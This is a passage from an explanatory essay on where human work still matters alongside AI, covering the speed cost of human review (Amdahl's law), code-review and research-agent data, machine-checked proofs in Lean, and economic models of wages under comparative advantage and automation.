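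Even where people's errors are different enough, other AI systems are alternatives for the same place in the pool. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to divide five forecasts among five models was to take two from one model, one each from three others and none from the fifth. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding a second or third bot is a cheap way to get that improvement, whereas Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Superforecasters may therefore not be a necessary part of the system.

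People may have a better chance on questions that are hard to score. Alexander says AI has yet to prove it can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. But without a record of past results, nobody can work out how much weight to give human forecasts either.

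## The slow step: human review in software, mathematics and research

A human step can improve a result but make the whole system uncompetitive, because everything after it has to wait. For example, a team of superforecasters may still improve a forecast after several weeks of work, but a customer who has to decide this afternoon will use the AI's forecast. This problem is easiest to see in software, mathematics and research, where AI now produces work faster than people can read it.

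### How much one slow step costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits how fast the program can run. The same arithmetic applies to people working with AI. If people do a share *s* of the original work time and the rest runs *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

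Suppose a project used to take 100 hours. People still do 20 hours of the work, and AI does the other 80 hours' worth 50 times faster. The AI's part now takes 1.6 hours, so the whole project takes 21.6 hours and is about 4.6 times faster than before. A competitor with no human step finishes in two hours, which is 50 times faster.

Doubling the AI's speed again would only raise the speed-up from 4.6 to 4.8, and no AI could raise it above 5 unless the human time fell. Halving the human time would raise it to 8.6. A manager who wants faster results would therefore gain most by changing the human part.

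Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes from start to finish. A firm with many projects can increase its output by hiring more reviewers and by having its AI work on other projects while one waits for review. But each customer still waits 21.6 hours, and the firm still pays for 20 hours of labour per project. The human share may also grow, because people have to read a program that an AI wrote, whereas they already know roughly what is in one they wrote themselves.

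Comparisons of AI with people often leave out this time. Margondai and colleagues discuss GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than professionals. That figure covers only running the model and omits the work of specifying the task, checking the answer and fitting it into the customer's work.

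### When a check pays for itself

A slow check can still be worthwhile if it prevents expensive mistakes. Reviewing an item pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides

If an AI gets 2% of items wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error would cost $10,000, then review is worth $120 an item. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour could spend up to 72 minutes on each item, ignoring other costs. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, review is worth $12 an item, which pays for about seven minutes.

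Wrong overrides don't shrink in the same way. Suppose the reviewer rejects 1% of the good items by mistake and each one costs $500 to redo. That comes to about $5 an item whatever the AI's error rate, a small deduction from $120 but a large one from $12. (Human correction, the condition for a team to beat a stronger AI, counts right and wrong overrides equally. Here each counts by what it saves or costs.)

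The rule also overstates the value of human review when a cheaper check is available. If a second model can catch, for a few cents, half of the errors the person would have caught, the person's review is worth only $60 or $6.

The loss from each error varies much more than the error rate does. Even if an AI makes mistakes on only 0.2% of items, spending $1,200 to review each item can be worthwhile if a mistake costs a million dollars. People also give AI bigger jobs as it improves, so the loss per error may rise even as errors become rarer. People will therefore probably stop reviewing routine work long before they stop reviewing bridge designs.

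### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

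The developers reached the target after ten months. The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
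| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total as before. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were silent approvals. It is impossible to tell from the records whether a silent approval means that the change was fine or that nobody read it properly.

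Code changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar changes by the same developer in the same month. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from busy reviewers rather than bad code. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the queue because those changes no longer needed a human reviewer.

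Two measures of quality showed no decline, as developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before and AI-written changes were no more likely than usual to need a quick fix afterwards. If human reviewers had been preventing many serious errors, some sign of their absence should have appeared. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer caught, which would make people less necessary but not show that review was useless. Colleagues who review each other's code also learn how it works, a benefit that the rule above leaves out. A company might not notice the loss of that knowledge until something broke and nobody could explain it.

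The company was an extreme case, with unlimited tools and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate was already only about 50% before such agents existed, and it has since fallen below 30%.

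### From code to finished software

Review is one of several stages between writing code and giving people something they can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using records of when each used AI. Autocomplete raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

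The gains from AI were smaller at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan, the developers using AI worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than those without it. IT Brew reports that developers working alongside agents produced 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. An elasticity of zero would mean they couldn't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25, if 180% more coding raises releases by 30%, unlimited coding would raise them by only about 33%. On this rough calculation, developers already have nearly all the benefit they can get from faster coding alone, and any further gain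 has to come from the work people still do.

That elasticity describes how people organised their work around the tools they had, and it could change once agents also test, review and release software. Demand may be another bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use. Perhaps developers released little of the extra code because nobody wanted it, in which case removing human reviewers wouldn't help. Commits and lines of code are also poor measures of useful work, because an agent can write long programs and save them in small steps.

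### What researchers hand over

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models, and they are lower for longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Some of this increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from improvements in the agents.

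How useful these percentages are depends on how long checking takes. Suppose every job would take a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes each failure from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 |

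At 25% the agent is hardly worth using. In the last row the person spends all their time checking work that is never wrong, and any manager who knew this would stop the checks. In practice nobody knows it, and it is hard to decide how close to 100% the agent must be before the checks can stop.

In real work, people often step in partway through an agent's task. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI's researchers can't be watching very closely. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, and more than two-thirds of researchers regularly had at least four agents working at once.

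Better AI can also shrink the human part, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI-testing organisation METR gave people eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those working with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. So the same person can supervise more as the models improve, at least on a task where they can check the result by timing the script.

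METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. That counts against the idea that human review will soon stop progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

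Where a human step falls in the process matters as much as how long it takes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without human intervention. A laboratory that ran an experiment every 20 minutes would complete 72 a day. If a person working an eight-hour day had to spend 20 minutes approving each experiment before the next could start, it would complete about 12. If the same person instead spent a whole day choosing the research question beforehand, the project would be delayed by only that day.

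King also thinks people are still better at choosing the question, because they can tell important problems from ones that are merely solvable. The researchers OpenAI interviewed made similar complaints about their agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

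Academic scientists already share this work with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. They usually came up with specific questions themselves and asked the AI to refine or assess them. They followed up on its output, for instance to have it checked or revised, after only about a third of requests, though more often when the work needed more expertise. The data can't show whether the other answers were good enough or just went unchecked. All three researchers have worked for OpenAI.

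### Mathematics with a mechanical checker

In mathematics, a machine can check proofs. Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which the author spells out every step so that a small program can test it against the rules of logic. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem is correct, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in September 2024, used Lean to let strangers work together. Its participants took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every pair, whether the first implies the second, which made about 22 million questions. Ordinary programs settled most of them quickly, and people invented new constructions for the hard ones. Language models contributed little of the mathematics. By April 2025 the participants had proved the answers in Lean. In a normal collaboration, somebody has to read each contribution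 and decide whether to trust its author, which keeps most teams small. In this project Lean checked each proof, so Tao didn't have to, and more people could take part in the rest of the work.

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

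Lean could take over the verification. Simplifying and clarifying help people understand the algorithm, and mathematicians value that understanding for its own sake. An engineer who only wants cheaper networks doesn't need it, and neither does an AI that builds on the result.

The mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October show why checking matters. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others the same day. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error that breaks a proof, but Lean would reject the proof. Many of the manuscripts did come with formal versions.

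People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A mistake in a definition can turn a famous conjecture into something trivial, and Lean will still accept a proof of it. But people may only have to check a half-page statement instead of a hundred-page proof. If Lean reduced the human share of a project from 20% to 1%, the speed-up in the earlier example would rise from 4.6 to about 34.

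Lean also can't determine which theorems are worth proving. There are infinitely many true mathematical statements, and almost all are dull. OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to work on, most of them presumably posed by people. Such lists are a one-time contribution, like crowd workers' labels, and models will use them up. An AI can propose new problems, and it could learn from old papers what interests mathematicians. But mathematicians partly decide whether it has chosen well, because much of pure mathematics has no purpose except to interest them. Choosing problems is therefore closer to deciding what the work is for than to doing it.

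### Two ways to read a bottleneck

Economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the optimistic reading in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, an example of how one bad part can ruin everything else. In their model, a job's value depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others.

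Suppose a job consists of writing and checking, a worker's quality at each task is a tenth of the hours spent on it, and the job's value is the product of the two qualities. A worker who divides ten hours equally scores 0.5 on both tasks, so the job is worth 0.25. If a machine takes over the writing, also at a quality of 0.5, the worker can spend all ten hours checking and reach 1. The job is then worth 0.5, twice as much as before, although the machine writes no better than the worker did. The employer should refuse a second machine that checks at 0.5, because the job would be worth only 0.25 again. Automating one task has made the worker harder to replace at the other, and wages can rise as a result.

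But firms also gain more from removing the bottleneck as AI improves. By Amdahl's formula, removing the human step makes a project 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) times as fast, where *s* is the human share of the work and *k* is the AI's speed relative to people. With a human share of 20%, the project becomes only 1.2 times as fast when the AI is twice as fast as people, and few firms would take much of a risk for that. When the AI is 50 times as fast, the project becomes 10.8 times as fast. So the better AI gets at everything else, the more a firm will pay someone to find a way to automate the last human task.

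The two readings are compatible. A worker can be well paid for a task that every developer is trying to automate, until one of them succeeds. How long this takes depends on how hard the task is to automate, which neither formula can predict.

The company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more people reviewing code than before, and gave most of the additional checking to AI. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker gains time because the number of jobs stays the same after automation. The company's reviewers didn't get that extra time, because AI coding tools doubled the number of changes each of them had to read. Workers lose the benefit of concentrating on one task if the machine creates more of that work than anyone can handle.

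OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents more than they value many of their colleagues. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to choose which colleagues to lose.

### Speeding up the reviewer

A firm that wants to keep its reviewers can try to make them faster with AI, which developers have been quick to adopt. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience of AI in reviewing.

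Reading a summary instead of the full work saves time, but the reviewer misses some errors. For the AI that makes a $10,000 error in 2% of items, an hour's full review costs $100 and is worth $120, a gain of $20. If the reviewer instead reads a summary for six minutes and catches half as many errors, the review costs $10 and is worth $60, a larger gain of $50. But if the AI that made the error also writes the summary, it may leave out the detail that would have alerted the reviewer. The reviewer then has little information that the AI lacks and is likely to make the same mistake.

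Reviewers can also check only the riskiest items. If the AI's error rate is 0.2% and a program can pick out a tenth of the items that contains 80% of the errors, the error rate in that tenth is 1.6%, and reviewing one of those items is worth $96, compared with $12 for an average item. This depends on knowing where errors are likely, and an AI that knew this perfectly could correct them itself. The survey found that 25% of developers use AI to decide which changes need most attention, but only 13% use it to choose between pull requests.

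Random sampling needs no such knowledge. It won't catch errors in unchecked items, but it can show whether the error rate has gone up. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a firm needs to check about 150 items if 2% are wrong and about 1,500 if 0.2% are. This is a lot for a small firm but very little for one that produces a million items a month. Sampling suits cheap, reversible work, because the firm has to be able to correct faults it finds in last week's output.

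Brain implants are the most ambitious idea. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. In 2023 two research groups reported using implants to help paralysed patients who couldn't speak, turning their brain activity into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. For a reviewer who can speak, such a device would be slower than talking.

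The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister expect that a person with even a perfect brain implant would still communicate at only about 10 bits per second, because the speed of thinking would limit them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that human behaviour runs at about this rate, while the senses take in around a billion bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit of information because English text is so predictable. Their estimates for other activities, from solving a Rubik's cube to reading, range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

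Other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied that this figure leaves out most of what a brain does, such as the constant small corrections that keep a person upright. That is a fair objection to the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but a code reviewer contributes deliberate judgement, and for that the estimate seems about right.

At 10 bits per second, a person can express 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, which is less data than an ordinary phone photo contains. Better tools might still make the reviewer three times as fast by removing everything irrelevant from the screen. In the first example, this would raise the speed-up from 4.6 to about 12, compared with 50 for the competitor with no human step.

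The limit matters much less when people make a few large choices. Picking one of a thousand research proposals takes only 10 bits, so the person could announce the decision in a second. Understanding the proposals well enough to choose might take a week, and the AI would have to wait, but only once per project.

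## Comparative advantage: whether people worse at everything would still be paid

A person who no longer improves an AI system's work might still earn a living elsewhere. Some economists think most people could do so even if AI becomes better than them at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Whoever gives up least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if they are bad at it. In the standard example, a businessman types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because every hour he spent typing would be an hour he couldn't spend making deals.

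The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this idea to AI. His argument has four steps:

1. The world has a limited amount of computing power at any given time, and people can work without using any.
2. Computing power spent on one task is unavailable for another, so its real cost is the value of the other work it could have done.
3. AI is further ahead of people at some tasks than at others.
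4. The owners of computing power therefore earn most by using it where AI is furthest ahead, which leaves other work for people.

In Smith's example, some computing power could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 of value in an hour with the patient. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it to see the patient would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human doctor should see the patient. Smith adds that AI might make customers so rich that they would be willing to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

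### What the wage would be

Smith's example doesn't include a wage, so here is a slightly fuller one with invented numbers. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour either designing chips or advising patients.

| | One machine, one hour | One person, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | $300 worth | $3 worth |
| Consultations | 10 | 2 |
| Design given up per consultation | $30 | $1.50 |

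The machine is 100 times better than a person at design and five times better at consultations. A city has 100 machines and 100 people, and wants 300 consultations an hour. If the people do 200 of them, ten machines can do the rest and the other 90 can produce $27,000 of design an hour. Without the people, 30 machines would have to see patients, and design would fall to $21,000. The people therefore add $6,000 an hour, or $60 each.

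Competition between hospitals would push the wage up to $60 but no higher, because a fifth of a machine-hour does the same work for that price. But the wage also depends on how many consultations the city wants. If it wanted only 100, half the people would have to look for design work, and competition for the remaining jobs would push the wage down towards $3.

The example also supports Smith's point that better AI doesn't by itself lower the wage. Suppose AI becomes ten times better at both tasks, so that a machine-hour produces $3,000 of design or 100 consultations. Each consultation still costs $30 of design, and the person still earns $60. This holds as long as machines remain scarce and design keeps its price.

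### When computing gets cheaper

Now suppose anyone can rent another machine for $30 an hour instead of $300. Firms will keep adding machines and taking on less valuable design projects until an extra hour of design is worth only $30. A hospital can then replace an hour of a person's work for $6, so the wage can't be higher than that. The person still has a comparative advantage in consultations, because the machine is still 100 times better at design and only five times better at seeing patients, but the tenfold fall in the cost of computing has cut the wage tenfold.

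Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI and therefore the value of what each machine could be doing instead. He concludes that no amount of computing can make comparative advantage irrelevant. This is true, but the wage depends on what *one more* machine costs, not on the value of the best work machines do. If a hospital can rent an extra machine for $30, it doesn't have to take one away from a project worth $2,000.

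The cost of computing for a given job is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen five- to tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, it has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At these rates, a tenfold cut takes between 11 and 17 months. Prices can keep falling even while chips are scarce, because part of the fall comes from models that need less computing for the same work.

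Smith's argument requires chips to be scarce, and they still are. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the best agents at once. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, while the world has about 3.5 billion workers. AI also cannot yet do every job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee.

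Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper so quickly. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than automation for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. But a tenfold annual fall is much faster than halving. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI then scored 16% and people averaged 62%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

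### Costs that come with people

The $60 wage assumes that working with a person costs nothing beyond the wage. In practice, someone has to explain the job, wait for the person to finish and correct mistakes. In the example, a machine needs 12 minutes to do what a person does in an hour. If it spends three minutes briefing the person and checking the work, hiring them saves only nine minutes of computing, worth $45. If the briefing and checking take more than 12 minutes, the person isn't worth hiring, however scarce computing is.

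This could happen as AI improves. An AI that became ten times faster at consultations could do the person's hour of work in 72 seconds. If it still needed three minutes to brief the person and check their work, the AI would save time by seeing the patients itself.

When the price of computing falls, the hospital's gain from hiring a person drops from $45 an hour to $4.50, but the cost of that person's mistakes doesn't fall, just as with wrong overrides in code review.

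The wage could also fall below the cost of living, as Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $6 an hour makes $12,000, while the US poverty line for one person is about $16,000. AI might make many goods cheaper, so $12,000 could buy more than it does now. But people also need land and energy, which AI uses too.

Smith takes this danger seriously and compares it to what happened to horses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, the land for stables and the human effort of caring for horses were worth more in other uses. In the same way, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed, and called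 for a limit on the land and energy that data centres may use. His case for high wages partly depends on governments keeping AI scarce.

Low wages need not mean poverty, because people can have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to collapse wages but leave most people much better off, partly through investment income. That is a reason to worry less about wages, except for people who own nothing.

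### An economy that can grow without people

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing and the supply of computing grows without limit. He also assumes that doubling all the labour and computing doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computing earn what they add to output.

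Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding anything else back. He suggests it might include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics.

He proves that AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep doing some supplementary work without it. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply of energy would stop growing and hold back everything else. The economy therefore has to use computing to produce energy too, even if people are relatively good at it and comparative advantage might suggest that they specialise in it.

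Once that happens, a worker in a bottleneck job earns the cost of the computing they save. Someone in supplementary work earns less than it would cost to replace them with computing, since otherwise an employer would automate the job. Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, and their share of total income shrinks towards zero. In the chip and hospital example, 100 people do as many consultations as 20 machines. If everyone earns the value of the computing they save, people receive about 17% of income when there are 100 machines (20/120), but 0.2% when there are 10,000.

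Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before and earn their old wages. This limits how far the wage in the example could fall, but Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the workers have to compete with AI for the land and materials they need to set up the zone. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with one that has no automation doesn't show whether workers would be better off than they are now. Even if total wages rose, people whose skills used to be rare could lose a lot.

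How suddenly wages fall depends on what holds automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the computing power, wages adjust gradually. If they have plenty of computing power but need a better algorithm, wages can drop as soon as someone finds one.

### Four scenarios for wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years before that point. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.) They divide all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing each needs. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least and moves up, while savings pay for more machines. The tasks depend on one another, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

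| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always harder tasks, and automation covers 1% of the remaining ones each year | Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | AI can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | AI can do every task after five years | Wages collapse after about three years |
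| Burst of automation | AI quickly takes over many tasks, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

In these scenarios, wages have collapsed when a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same amount of work. This can happen while some tasks still need people. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they start to fall, eventually by about 85%. The fall ends when machines can do all but one in eleven tasks. Wages fall because everyone who has lost other work competes for the few tasks that remain.

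The recovery in the last scenario comes from investment, which makes machines more plentiful and so makes the tasks that only people can do valuable again. But Korinek and Suh find that a scarce natural resource can prevent this. In their business-as-usual scenario, adding a resource that receives a tenth of all income makes wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than the equivalent machines.

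The results depend heavily on the unknown number of tasks that AI will never do. Smith, who recommends the paper, accepts that wages could suddenly collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* objects that the pessimistic case depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. Evidence that AI is good at many tasks doesn't show that it can replace people at all of them.

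### If people prefer human work

The strongest reply to the pessimists in 2026 is that some things can't have a perfect substitute, because customers want a person to make them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. It supposes that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, *K*, and human work, *L*, as follows:

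satisfaction = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most one. But the supply of human work is limited, while machine-made goods keep multiplying until one more adds almost nothing. With one unit of human work per person, the share of income people spend on it rises from 12% when they have two units of machine-made goods to 52% when they have five and 99% when they have ten.

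Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero. Rich people will want other scarce things besides human work, and may spend their money on beaches, old paintings or extra years of life, or on better weapons and lawyers than their rivals have. Enjoying human work also takes time, so someone who could spend the evening on far better machine-made entertainment might not go to a human concert even if it were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the US economy today, so they would have to grow enormously to support most workers.

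### Hiring and pay so far

Employers have begun to hire fewer people for some jobs that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Pay changed much less than employment.

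*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found something similar in Denmark. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. In the adopting firms, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in other occupations. Wages didn't change, and the effect was too small to show up in national employment.

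*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from an investment company, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The report measured exposure by how people use Anthropic's Claude and compared whole occupations instead of age groups or firms, which may explain part of the difference.

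None of this can settle whether comparative advantage will protect people, because AI isn't yet better at everything. Under the theory, people would also move from jobs where AI is far ahead to other jobs, so a fall in hiring for jobs exposed to AI is consistent with it. A lasting fall in wages or employment across the whole economy would be much stronger evidence against Smith's optimism.

### Employed but not necessary, necessary but not employed

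Smith could be right about jobs without people remaining necessary parts of the most capable thinking systems. The people who see patients in the example have jobs, but the chip-design system runs without them. Each person helps it only by freeing 12 minutes of computing per hour. If the number of machines grew a hundredfold, the system's customers would hardly notice if all the people stopped working. Restrepo similarly argues that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

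The hospital may still need those people. If they cost less than the computing that would replace them, removing them would make its service worse for the same money. Comparative advantage can keep people in some human-in-the-loop systems just because they are cheap. But they are least likely to be cheap in the most capable systems, where other work has to wait for them. If 100 machines wait ten minutes for a person to answer a question, the delay costs $5,000 at the original price of computing. Employers would rather put people where nothing valuable has to wait for them, and people who work there have no control over what the most capable systems do.

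People can also be necessary without being paid. Nobody paid reCAPTCHA's users for the words they typed, and patients won't earn a wage for deciding how much pain they would accept.

Some people will be both employed and necessary, at least for a time, like the specialists whom AI developers pay to write and mark difficult tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models another such group, people who are better at coordinating work than at doing it. In the model, as AI improves, these coordinators move from human teams to AI teams, which produce more with their help. People who are better at doing the work lose their jobs, while the coordinators keep theirs at lower wages.

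## Kept by rule or preference: human steps that no longer improve the result

An operator may keep a human step that no longer improves the result because customers prefer it, a law requires it, or the step consists of a person saying what they want. None of these reasons depends on people outperforming AI, so a better model doesn't automatically remove them. But a person whose involvement is required can still have no influence on what the system does.

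### Saying what the work is for

Only the patient can decide how much pain to accept for another year of life. If a hospital acted on a model's guess instead of asking, most patients would object even if the guess was right.

An AI can infer much of what people want and ask them only rarely. Relatives already guess for patients who are too ill to speak. A 2006 review of 16 studies by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted the patient's choice correctly only 68% of the time. Bioethicists have since proposed training a model to make these predictions, and it could do better than the stand-ins without being very accurate.

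As with reviewing an AI's work, an AI assistant should ask a question only when the expected loss it would prevent by asking is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose booking the wrong hotel costs a customer $50, and answering a question takes $1 worth of their attention. The assistant should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. Once it knows the customer well enough to be 99% sure, it should book the room without asking. Before surgery, the possible loss is so large that it should ask even if it is 99.9% sure. Better models would therefore take over many small decisions, which can add up to most of a person's week, and leave the large ones to people.

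People also tend to choose from options that someone else has prepared. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagine politicians who still officially make the decisions, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. The politicians can reject a proposal, but a law that no AI system suggests may never come to a vote.

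### Watching people play

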